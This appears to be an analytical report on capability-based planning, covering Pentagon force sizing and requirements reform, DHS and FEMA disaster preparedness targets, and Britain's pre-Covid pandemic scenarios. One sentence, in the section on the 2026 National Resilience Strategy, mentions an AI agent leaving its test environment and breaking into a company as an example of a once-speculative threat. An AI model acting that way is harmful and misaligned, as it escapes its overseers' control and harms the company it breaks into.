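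GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that little of this worked as designed. Building and approving the Detailed View for a single scenario took one to two years, because officials wanted everyone involved to agree and the services wanted enough detail to run their models of whole campaigns. The finished view was hard to vary, which defeated much of its purpose. CAPE stopped making new Detailed Views in 2012. Some of the detail then moved into the Joint Staff's documents, which made them slower to produce, and the Joint Staff stopped producing them in 2015. By September 2018 the library had no Detailed View for any threat. The services updated the older documents themselves, so their analyses no longer had the same starting point.

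The services also rarely tested the assumptions that mattered most. All four tended to assume their forces would be highly ready for a war, although they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. Officials in the three central offices said the services had used their role in drafting the common documents to get favoured units included. A study that starts from the planned force and assumes it is in good condition is likely to find that the planned force is needed.

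Officials from the services and from the central offices told GAO that the services were reluctant to carry out or share more adventurous studies because the results might reduce their forces or limit their options. This is the strongest evidence in the audits that planners defend existing programmes, because some of it came from the services themselves. The claim about favoured units is weaker, because it came from offices that compete with the services for influence. The Pentagon complained that parts of the audit reflected the views of particular organisations, and said that the services routinely tested assumptions internally.

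The services also had a less self-interested explanation. Most of each year's budget was already committed to pay, contracts and existing units, and they had few analysts, so they did not usually study large changes unless told to. When leaders did ask, the answers could be useful. For its 2019 budget, the Air Force examined how different rates of buying F-35 fighters would affect risk. It found that it could lower the risk if it kept the rate steady, instead of raising it, and spent the savings on munitions.

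The Pentagon had no body or routine process for comparing options across the services, such as more ships against more squadrons, even as the Navy proposed to enlarge its fleet by up to 25 per cent and the Air Force its squadrons by 24 per cent. That left the choices to the annual budget review, which had time to examine only limited changes. In a 2016 memorandum, the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman wrote that wars and major budget cuts, rather than Support for Strategic Analysis, had caused the large shifts in spending since the Cold War.

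### The requirements system

The Pentagon used a separate system to decide which new capabilities to develop. The Joint Staff created the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS, in 2003 to find gaps in what the services could do together and recommend ways to fill them. Its senior board, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, had to approve, or "validate", a service's statement of what it needed. The council consists of the services' vice chiefs and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

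GAO reported in a 2007 audit that JCIDS was not yet identifying gaps and duplication across the department as intended. Programmes in the system moved forward with little early examination of whether they were feasible or what they would cost.

Later critics concentrated on delay and paperwork. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, and Dan Patt calculated that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel who had also worked on force planning at the Pentagon, told the magazine that the vice chiefs had come to support one another's requirements in return for support for their own. Gunzinger's criticism is the more serious one for sizing forces, because a council that trades approvals cannot identify the requests that the country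 could do without, however quickly it works.

On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), a text of the order dated 7 November, makes each service responsible for its own requirements. The council now validates them only where the law requires it, and each year it ranks the main operational problems facing the forces. A new board under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman selects problems from the top of the list and recommends how to spend a reserve fund, which CAPE is to hold back from the services' budgets starting with fiscal year 2027. Engineers work with companies to test possible solutions.

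The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported that it gave the services more authority and tied requirements more directly to funding. Briefing slides titled *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* define a "joint operational problem" as a challenge that prevents the forces from achieving an objective. The stated aim is to routinely solve the hardest of these problems within a single budget cycle, using funded equipment that works together. Officials no longer need consensus and should encourage productive disagreement. For urgent needs in a current conflict, the slides set out a 15-day approval process that accepts compromises in training and upkeep for speed.

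Some of these changes respond to the earlier failures. Dropping the search for consensus removes an obstacle that had narrowed the 1997 review and slowed Support for Strategic Analysis. A ranked list of problems is also closer to Davis's operational challenges than to a list of equipment. But a ranking does not set quantities or settle whether the forces must be able to solve the first and second problems at the same time. Returning requirements to the services also risks restoring the situation that frustrated Rumsfeld, unless the board and its reserve are strong enough to correct it. The November order does not specify the size of the reserve.

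### Faster, but buying what?

Gunzinger considered the new arrangement a clear improvement but had two reservations. The first was that the order did not give the policy office, which writes the defence strategy, a place on the new board. This may matter less than it seems, because the order says that the ranked problems should follow from that strategy. The second, which is harder to answer, was that officials should compare the cost of achieving the same effect by different means, since a weapon can meet a requirement and be approved in 15 days but still be a poor purchase. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of the Army's long-range hypersonic missile, which can strike distant targets but, according to advocates of such comparisons, at a cost that is hard to justify when a reusable aircraft could do the same job.

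Speeding up approval may not shorten the whole process much, either. Admiral Christopher Grady, then Vice Chairman, said that faster requirements would have no value unless the Pentagon also reformed how it buys equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* identifies immature technology as another obstacle, which changes to the approval process would not fix.

By the summer of 2026, auditors had found signs that fielding weapons faster left the Pentagon knowing less about their quality. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes GAO's finding that, after workforce reductions, weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Because these shortfalls are undocumented, existing forces look more capable to planners than they are, which hides part of the capability gap.

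GAO's newest assessment, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December, found that the old policies had contributed to billions of dollars of spending on capabilities that did not consistently meet the forces' needs or arrive on time. New weapon systems took 12 years on average to arrive. The services' reform plans included some practices that leading companies use, such as giving interested parties a say in decisions about groups of related programmes. The plans fell short on developing products in repeated small steps and on letting the managers of those groups make trade-offs. Some people in the services hesitated to give managers that power, and the services had difficulty coordinating requirements, budgets and purchasing, which they had long handled separately. GAO mainly assessed whether the plans would deliver useful equipment sooner. It is too early to tell whether the ranked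 problems and reserve fund lead to better choices about quantity.

A GAO audit of munitions in November dealt with quantity more directly, finding that the military had no overarching plan to improve its stockpiles, partly because nobody was responsible for producing one (Lawrence, 2026, *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles*). The Pentagon largely accepted GAO's recommendations. Nineteen years earlier, GAO had similarly found that nobody was responsible for capability-based planning as a whole.

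### A bad method or a badly run one?

In its reply to the 2019 audit, the Pentagon asked GAO to acknowledge that Support for Strategic Analysis had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound. It blamed poor management and the unwieldy way the many offices involved had carried out the process. GAO answered that its three findings already reflected difficulties in carrying out the process as intended, so their positions were close.

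The history gives this defence some support. In 1997 planners modelled two named wars, and in 2006 they were supposed to be using capability-based planning. Both times they left the planned force largely unchanged without seriously testing a different one. Because the same fault appeared under both methods, it probably came from the organisation. Support for Strategic Analysis also departed from the method its advocates had described. Davis and the National Research Council had recommended simple models that planners could run across many cases, but the Pentagon spent up to two years on a detailed account of a single case.

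Other weaknesses come more from the method itself. Officials must compare unlike things, such as a submarine and an infantry brigade, and they had trouble developing the measures of risk needed to do so. The method also depends on information from the services, which know the most about their own forces and have the most to lose from the results. Better management could reduce these difficulties, but any organisation that adopted the method would face them. Attempted repairs failed in 2014 and 2016, and even a sound method may not be very useful if a department with thousands of planners cannot carry it out.

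The two most useful analyses in these audits were the second run of Operational Availability 06 and the Air Force's study of its F-35 purchases. Both were modest and needed no new planning system. In each case, senior leaders told their analysts to change an important assumption and report the effect.

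## Fifteen disaster scenarios and the US homeland security targets

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took up capability-based planning while the Pentagon was still learning to use it. On 17 December 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8, which ordered the new department to set a national preparedness goal for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. According to *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005), a report for Congress, the goal had to include "measurable readiness priorities and targets" that balanced the danger against the resources needed to deal with it. The directive, quoted in *Homeland Security and Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005), defined preparedness as the existence of the necessary plans, procedures, policies, training and equipment. This definition set no quantities, so DHS borrowed the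 Pentagon's method to set them, although most of the people and equipment it was planning for belonged to other organisations.

### From fifteen scenarios to 37 capabilities

The work began with 15 National Planning Scenarios from the White House's Homeland Security Council. The council did not present them as likely events. It wanted to show the full range of what governments might have to do. Bea lists the harm projected for each:

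| Scenario | Cause | Projected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in a large city | Terrorists | At least 450,000 evacuated |
| Anthrax attack on a city | Terrorists | 13,000 dead or injured |
| Pandemic influenza | Natural | 87,000 dead, 300,000 in hospital |
| Pneumonic plague | Terrorists | 2,500 dead, 7,000 injured |
| Blister agent | Terrorists | 150 dead, 70,000 in hospital |
| Toxic industrial chemicals | Terrorists | 350 dead, 1,000 in hospital |
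| Nerve agent | Terrorists | 6,000 dead |
| Chlorine tank explosion | Terrorists | 17,500 dead, 100,000 in hospital |
| Major earthquake | Natural | 1,400 dead, 100,000 in hospital |
| Major hurricane | Natural | 1,000 dead, 1 million evacuated |
| Radiological "dirty bombs" | Terrorists | 180 dead |
| Conventional bombs | Terrorists | 100 dead, 450 in hospital |
| Contaminated food | Terrorists | 300 dead, 400 in hospital |
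| Foot-and-mouth disease in livestock | Terrorists | No human casualties |
| Cyber attack on the financial system | Terrorists | No casualties, millions of dollars lost |

Planners then listed what responders would have to do in these events in a Universal Task List, which held nearly 4,800 tasks by 2007. DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) grouped the most important tasks under 37 capabilities, such as laboratory testing, search and rescue, and mass care (shelter and food for people forced from their homes). It left out routine firefighting and seasonal floods, which DHS assumed local services could already handle.

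Davis had reduced his own fifteen scenarios to seven missions. DHS produced a much longer list, with 37 capabilities and thousands of tasks. A mayor could find almost any emergency job in it, but little help in deciding which to fund first.

### The anthrax scenario, step by step

The list sets numerical targets for some capabilities. The working groups that wrote it, drawn from government, companies and voluntary organisations, assumed that the anthrax attack might expose 2 million people in one metropolitan area, all of whom would need antibiotics. They set a time limit of 48 hours from the state or local decision to hand out medicine, and called for 47 dispensing centres to meet it, which together would serve 47,667 people an hour.

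At that rate, serving 2 million people takes 42 hours, leaving six hours to open the centres. Each centre has to serve about 1,014 people an hour, or one every three and a half seconds, day and night. DHS states that this assumes every centre always has enough staff and works at full capacity, and that people arrive in a steady flow and divide themselves evenly among the centres. The groups also assumed that local medicines would not be enough and that federal supplies would arrive within 12 hours of the decision to send them.

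The calculation has the same form as Davis's sum for aircraft:

centres needed = people ÷ (hours left × people served per centre per hour)

The first row below is the official target. The other rows change the hours, assuming no centre can start until federal supplies arrive at hour 12, or halve each centre's rate of work.

| Hours left | People per centre per hour | Centres needed |
|---|---|---|
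| 42 | 1,014 | 47 |
| 36 | 1,014 | 55 |
| 42 | 507 | 94 |
| 36 | 507 | 110 |

Both changes are plausible, and together they more than double the requirement. DHS published only the figure of 47 centres, which it also expressed as one for every 42,554 residents.

It took that figure from the anthrax scenario alone. For mass care it relied mainly on the earthquake, and checked the others only to see whether adjustments were needed. The fifteen scenarios therefore broadened the list of capabilities, but the quantities still came from what Davis called point scenarios. The groups noted that several attacks at once could use up federal supplies, but did not calculate how much more would be needed.

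The earthquake target also left unclear who should hold the capacity. The groups assumed that 313,000 people would need shelter and that one team could run a shelter for 250 people, which gives 1,252 teams. They then set targets by community size, with six teams for a town of up to 10,000 people and 300 for a city of 250,000 to 500,000. At the top of each band, that is enough to shelter 15 per cent of residents. Across the whole country at the time, 15 per cent was about 45 million people, more than 140 times the number in the scenario. DHS did not intend every town to keep this capacity permanently, and expected communities to share. But it also described the suggested division of responsibilities as neither a mandate nor federal policy, so a town could not tell from the list whether it should own six shelter teams or borrow them.

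DHS told the groups not to let their knowledge of current resources limit their thinking. This kept them from repeating the Pentagon's mistake of starting with the existing force and finding that it was about right. But DHS then called the results "ideal states of preparedness" and promised no federal money for them. The target list lacked the budget that forces choices, which is part of Davis's definition of the method.

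### Caudle's comparison with defence

In August 2005 Sharon Caudle, then an assistant director at GAO, compared the department's early work with defence practice on 12 points. Her standard for defence practice came largely from defence ministries' own accounts of how they planned, and the Pentagon did not always meet it.

Caudle's first major concern was that terrorists cause 12 of the 15 events in the scenario set. DHS later explained that it included extra terrorism scenarios because the country had less experience of terrorism than of natural disasters. Caudle reported an argument for the opposite approach, in which communities build capabilities for the disasters they are likely to have, at a scale they can afford, and expand them for a large attack with regional and federal help. This is the better rule for deciding quantities, because a city will maintain equipment that it regularly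 uses. However, some attacks create needs that a flood does not, such as decontamination or protecting rescuers from a second attack. Planners face the same choice between these approaches for AI-enabled threats, since officials have little experience of them either.

DHS also had no planning horizons, and its scenarios all took place in the present. Canada's defence ministry, by contrast, plans separately for the next five years, for five to fifteen years ahead, and for ten to thirty. Caudle warned that agencies might buy what suited them next year and find it obsolete in five years. Without planning horizons, agencies also had no way to decide which capacities would take so long to build that they should start early.

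There was also no clear process for turning the lists into spending. City councils, state legislatures and Congress each control their own budgets, and nobody had worked out how they would use the lists when voting on those budgets. Caudle suggested a formal board with federal, state and local members.

Her last point concerned who owned the plan. DHS hired consultants to write long drafts and then asked states and cities for their reactions, citing the directive's tight deadlines. State and local officials objected. Under the directive, their federal preparedness grants, worth roughly $3.6 billion in 2005, depended on adopting strategies consistent with the national goal. Some feared that they would become individually accountable for every item on the lists, which Caudle thought might encourage them to tick off tasks and lose sight of the result. By 2007 DHS was describing its approach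 as a "consensus of the community", with four national workshops and more than 120 national associations involved. That was wider involvement than Caudle had found, but attending a workshop did not commit an association's members to paying for anything.

### Capacity without a commander

American emergency services belong to thousands of local governments, states, companies and charities, so nobody can move them around the country or trade one unit for another as a military commander could.

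Even counting emergency resources is difficult. If two neighbouring counties have 20 ambulances each and agree to help each other, each may report that it can call on 40. A planner who adds the reports gets 80, but only 40 exist, and an earthquake that hits both counties will leave neither with any to lend. Caudle found that many emergency plans relied on such agreements without fully identifying the equipment involved. She also expected local politics to push communities towards owning a complete set of basic services instead of relying on their neighbours. A region could therefore pay for the same specialised team several times and still overestimate how much help it would have.

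Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, killing more than 1,000 people and driving over a million from their homes. The hurricane scenario, written the year before, had projected 1,000 deaths and a million people evacuated. The planners greatly underestimated the economic damage, projecting millions of dollars when the real figure exceeded $100 billion. Although they had projected the human toll quite accurately, tens of thousands of people still waited for days in New Orleans for food, water and transport. President Bush and Louisiana's governor could not agree on a single command, so the National Guard and the regular forces worked under separate chains of command.

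The first version of the target list was only months old when Katrina struck. No city could have recruited and trained new teams in that time, so the hurricane was a fairer test of federal priorities than of the list. On those priorities, Bea notes that in 2005 states and cities could use certain preparedness grants for exercises only if the scenario involved terrorism.

The guidelines DHS published with the 2007 list took account of Hurricane Katrina and a 2006 review of state and city evacuation plans, according to Government Technology's *DHS Releases National Preparedness Guidelines*. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (Thomas, Shelton and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the research organisation CNA, describes a series of such corrections, in which emergency managers concentrated on terrorism after 2001, on large natural disasters after Katrina, and on public health after the 2009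 influenza pandemic. A varied set of scenarios should prevent these swings in focus, but officials kept returning to the most recent disaster.

Command also remains a problem. When Hurricane Helene hit six states in September 2024, each state ran its own operations centre. Thomas and colleagues found that the bodies above these centres were not designed for so many states competing for the same people and supplies at once. Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, and the government usually has no authority to command them in an emergency.

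### Communities that set their own targets

After a new presidential directive in 2011, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, moved away from a single national list of quantities. States, territories and other communities that receive certain grants now set their own targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). Each community picks the threats that worry it most, estimates the effects each would have, and decides what its response would need to achieve. It then rates itself against those targets in the Stakeholder Preparedness Review.

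FEMA supplies standard wording for many of the targets, and each community fills in the numbers. For example, a mass care target might read (with invented figures): "Within 24 hours of an incident, provide emergency shelter for 5,000 people, and maintain it for 14 days." If the community judges that it could shelter 3,000 people, it reports a capability gap of 2,000 places.

This is a proper requirement, set by people who know the local buildings and roads, and it gives communities the ownership that Caudle found missing. But the same officials set the target and assess the result, so they can close the gap by lowering the target to 3,000. They may also have reason to report a large gap when applying for a grant or a small one before an election. Adding up the local gaps doesn't give the national gap, because one state may be planning for an earthquake and its neighbour for a flood, and both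 may be counting on the same outside help.

### The 2020 audit

GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) examined what this system had achieved. FEMA had given states and communities more than $52 billion in preparedness grants since 2002. In fiscal years 2013 to 2018, the recipients put $7.3 billion of the $8.3 billion in grants into response, prevention, and capabilities useful for every kind of work, such as planning. They also rated themselves best prepared in these areas. The grants may have produced the higher ratings, or communities may have kept investing in what they already did well.

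Cybersecurity and disaster housing had both been in the lowest category since 2013. FEMA encouraged communities to address known gaps but did not require them to use their grants to do so. Low ratings over that many years are good evidence of a problem, even when they are self-assessed, but planners cannot tell from them how many analysts or how much equipment would solve it.

FEMA could not supply that figure. It had known about gaps in the communities' capabilities since 2012, but had not worked out what steps would close them or what resources all levels of government would need. It also had not assessed the federal government's own capabilities, so it could not compare local gaps with the federal help available. GAO had called for more quantitative data in 2011, and FEMA was still introducing a method for collecting it nine years later. FEMA had also completed reviews of only 29 per cent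 of the disasters from 2017 to 2019, so it lacked some of the best evidence on whether communities' self-ratings were accurate.

### Reform since 2022

FEMA carried out the first federal self-assessment in 2022 and identified 24 national capability gaps. By December 2023 it had drafted an investment strategy that set out the resources needed to address six of them. The White House budget office approved the strategy in May 2024, more than twenty years after Bush's directive. FEMA said that it would cover the other 18 gaps in 2025 and 2026, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented.

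The Trump administration then changed the purpose of the system. In March 2025 the president ordered a review of national preparedness policies, including the "process and metrics for federal responsibility", and the creation of a National Risk Register to measure risks to infrastructure, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). According to the order, as quoted by the news site MeriTalk, preparedness is "most effectively owned and managed" by states, communities and individuals.

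The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, goes further and declares that the all-hazards approach, which prepares for whatever different disasters have in common, "has reached the limit of its utility". The administration wants to replace it with spending that follows measured risk and shows a return. The strategy sets no quantities and leaves the ranking of risks to the register, which the government has not yet put into use. It also calls for realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", but does not explain how officials should distinguish a speculative event from one that has simply not happened yet. A few years ago, an AI agent that left its test environment and broke into a company would probably have counted as speculative.

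Moving responsibility to the states also affects how much capacity the country needs in total. In a hypothetical case where an emergency requires 100 specialists and at most two of ten states face one at once, the states need 200 specialists if they share them, but 1,000 if each keeps its own. The White House calls for states to help one another, for a list of assets that could be used anywhere in the country, and for federal reinforcement when a disaster exceeds a state's means. Sharing reduces the total needed only if those arrangements work, and the strategy does not specify how large the federal reinforcement would be.

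FEMA is rebuilding, but its approach to disaster aid has left states unsure what support they can count on (Brown, 2026, *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*). David Richardson, who led the agency in 2025 and worked to eliminate it, now says the administration has dropped that aim (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). A panel appointed by President Trump has suggested changes that would shift more of the burden to state and local agencies, according to an analysis described by CBS News (*New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*). By contrast, supporters of a bipartisan bill, the FEMA Act, told Congress in July that it would make help easier to get (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*).

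In October, FEMA's head told state officials to build up the reserves and capabilities to handle most disasters without federal help, according to Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). A month later, the administrator, Cameron Hamilton, promised a House panel significant changes but gave no details (News From The States, 2026, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*).

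The National Preparedness Goal, which came out of the 2011 directive, covers natural hazards, terrorism, pandemics, and cyber and industrial incidents. In August 2026 Thomas and colleagues pointed out that it has no distinct scenario for a military attack or coercion by another state. They want the government to add one, because the goal shapes which capabilities federal grants pay for. Such a scenario would change how much capability the country needs, as well as which kinds. The National Guard is a mainstay of disaster response, but in a conflict with another state much of it might already be overseas when an attack cut off power or water at home.

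## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

Britain entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a national pandemic plan but no official scenario for a new virus, other than influenza, that could infect the whole country. In 2019, many people at home and abroad thought Britain was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined that belief first, and its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The Inquiry, which can compel witnesses and documents, had collected more than 200 witness statements and 18,000 relevant documents. This makes its report the clearest record of a set of planning scenarios that omitted the event that occurred.

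### How a scenario got onto the list

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the national risk assessment. The assessment is classified, but since 2008 the government has published a version called the National Risk Register. The Secretariat chose to group similar risks instead of listing every danger, and gave each group one *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a severe but plausible version for departments and local services to plan against.

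A scenario had to pass several tests to get onto the list, including one for likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019, they excluded any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years. A scenario also had to represent the consequences of its group well enough.

A coronavirus pandemic would hardly have failed the likelihood test. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on disease surveillance, told the Inquiry that one had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. It was missing because officials assumed that influenza could stand for all pandemics. For other new infections they had a separate scenario, but a very small one:

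| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new infection: deaths | Other new infection: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza deaths expected in the 2016 and 2019 plans are 2.5 per cent of the people expected to fall ill, the same rate as in the government's 2011 pandemic strategy. The number rose in 2019 because planners expected more people to fall ill, not a deadlier virus.

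The health department modelled the other scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and caused one confirmed infection in Britain. The department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that a new outbreak was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still used SARS as its only model. By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over 1,100 times the number in the 2019 scenario.

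### Why nobody measured the gap

Neither of the British planners' two scenarios called for mass testing, contact tracing or isolation, though for opposite reasons. Because the planners had no requirement for these capabilities, they could not identify a gap in them.

Planners assumed that they could not stop pandemic influenza from spreading. According to the 2011 strategy, it would almost certainly "not be possible to contain or eradicate a new virus". They assumed that between 1 and 4 per cent of the sick would need hospital care, which means 335,000 to 1.34 million patients if half of a population of 67 million fell ill. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Under those assumptions, the country needed hospital beds, mortuaries and cover for absent staff, but it did not need to trace the contacts of millions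 of people, because tracing would not change the result.

Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would end an outbreak of the SARS-like infection while it was small, so a few specialist teams and wards would be enough. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England commissioned four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds in each. Public Health England, the agency that developed new tests, described a few hundred cases as "large scale". Duncan Selbie, its former chief executive, told the Inquiry that the agency had never planned to carry out mass testing.

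No scenario combined a pandemic-scale outbreak with a chance of slowing it. An auditor who checked every bed and laboratory against its intended scenario could have missed the lack of a national testing system. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry returned to the subject in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, according to a summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, but it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and by March widespread community testing had temporarily stopped.

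### The Inquiry's five flaws

Hallett identifies five flaws in British risk assessment, starting with the reliance on a single scenario. She thinks it was rational to plan for an influenza pandemic and for a small outbreak of something else, but not to plan only for those two. She wants planners to consider diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01 per cent to more than 10 per cent of the people they infect. If half of a population of 67 million caught the disease, deaths would range from 3,350 to more than 3.35 million, and governments would respond differently at each extreme.

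Planners need to vary their assumptions about symptomless infection as well as deaths. Symptomless infection was not widespread in SARS, so health workers could find most carriers by looking for sick people. It was widespread in Covid-19, so tracing that begins with sick people misses many of the infected. By using SARS as their only model, officials assumed that symptomless infection would not be widespread, which made tracing look easy.

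The second flaw was planning for the effects of a pandemic without asking how to prevent them. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, called this a "flawed doctrine" and a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. Hancock had an interest in blaming doctrine because he had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months before Covid-19 arrived. But Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised the same problem with the prime minister in 2013 and with officials twice in 2014. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with Hancock. Whitty accepted that planners had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

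Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because nobody could predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. That is reasonable for describing the danger. To decide what to buy, however, a government also needs to estimate how many deaths it would expect if it had a given capability. The capability's value is the difference between the two figures.

The fifth flaw, the weak link between the assessment and the plan, follows from this. Hallett wants officials to identify a risk, build the capabilities needed to meet it, then reassess the risk using the capabilities the country actually has, since the same virus is less dangerous to a country that can test and trace at scale. British officials did not reliably check that their plans existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS.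 The Inquiry asked for it several times, but the government never produced a UK-wide plan, and Hallett is not satisfied that there ever was one.

The other two flaws were that officials paid little attention to how one emergency can set off another and to people who were already vulnerable. The Treasury had not planned for the economic effects of keeping people at home, and national output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Poor health also affects how much capacity is needed, because an unhealthy population needs more hospital beds for the same virus.

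### Exercises that found the problems

Britain held many outbreak exercises, which exposed many of the gaps in its preparations. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the country's first SARS case, identified a need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare capacity in the health service. That year Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the national laboratory service, advised the country to build up local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against relying on quick fixes in each new crisis.

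Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with MERS, another coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. At that ratio, 10,000 cases would have produced 130,000 contacts to trace, but nobody extended the exercise to that scale. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never completed the paper or the work on quarantine.

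Exercise Cygnus followed that October, with more than 950 participants over three days. It simulated an influenza pandemic causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers set it in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping the virus at the start. Britain had planned for influenza, yet the exercise report judged the country's preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

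In February 2017 a committee of ministers asked for plans for different kinds of pandemic and for work on more radical ways to control transmission. Officials created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board but left both requests out of its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again. The board missed its original deadline of early 2018, then did not meet for a year from November 2018 while staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Brexit therefore explains only part of the delay. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

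### The case for the planners

British planners had good reason to put influenza first. The 1918 pandemic killed about 228,000 people in Britain, and four more influenza pandemics followed. Before Covid-19, SARS and MERS had together killed fewer than 2,000 people worldwide. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. She also accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown virus on the scale of Covid-19.

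Katharine Hammond, who led the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that a government cannot plan for everything. The aim was to use good scenarios to identify capabilities that the country could adapt quickly. Officials summed up this idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hammond's staff also lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios.

Hammond's argument resembles the case for capability-based planning, and it holds for some capabilities, such as hospital beds and protective equipment, which are useful against many respiratory diseases. But officials were also repeating the Cold War assumption that a force built for the largest war could handle all the smaller ones. After lockdowns and vaccines, Covid-19 had killed far fewer people than the influenza scenario assumed, but responding to it still required capabilities that the influenza plan did not include.

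Planners need a scenario to start from, but not a separate one for every virus. Under Davis's approach, they would have taken the influenza scenario and varied a few assumptions, such as how fast the disease spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, and whether isolation slows it. They could then have discovered the need for mass testing without predicting a coronavirus. A simple model might also have addressed part of Hammond's concern about staff time.

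The warnings predated Covid-19, although Hallett has the advantage of knowing which virus came. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of priorities for urgent research in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unidentified pathogen.

### Would more scenarios have changed spending?

There is some evidence that scenarios shaped what the government prepared. Officials set up the eight specialist beds for small outbreaks. For influenza, they drafted an emergency law and partly prepared to manage large numbers of deaths. A scenario in which the country could slow a large outbreak might have led to at least a plan for mass testing.

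But being on the list did not guarantee funding. Cygnus had exposed serious weaknesses in social care, which was part of the influenza scenario, yet in August 2017 Hammond reported that the health department had still not committed enough resources to the work. Hospitals already ran at full capacity every winter, so keeping capacity in reserve would have left less for patients waiting for treatment. South Korea built extra beds and a network of public and private laboratories, but only after MERS had spread through its hospitals. More scenarios would probably have strengthened the case for British spending but not secured it.

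Hallett judges that investing in testing and tracing would "plainly" have been worthwhile, given what Covid-19 cost. That is convincing in hindsight, but a finance minister in 2018 would have needed to know how many tests a day the country should be able to run, how many deaths they might prevent, and what the laboratories would cost in years without a pandemic.

The official figures did not show how many lives a testing system would save. Hancock's first briefing as health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these to get an average of 22,500 deaths a year would be a mistake, because the 3 per cent is the frequency of ordinary pandemics, not of one that extreme. It comes from counting three twentieth-century pandemics, which killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain.

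### What the government has changed

In January 2021, the Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first outside review of its method. The academy recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and putting less emphasis on likelihood. The 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, though Hallett considered the improvements unfinished.

In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single reasonable worst case. Departments must now consider several scenarios, and the UK Health Security Agency, which took over much of Public Health England's work, also examines cases in which countermeasures reduce the harm. But the government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for "developing generic response capabilities". This is a weakness because the old influenza scenario failed in that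 role. The government also rejected Hallett's proposal to stop giving a single department the lead for each of the largest emergencies, although it gave the Cabinet Office a larger role.

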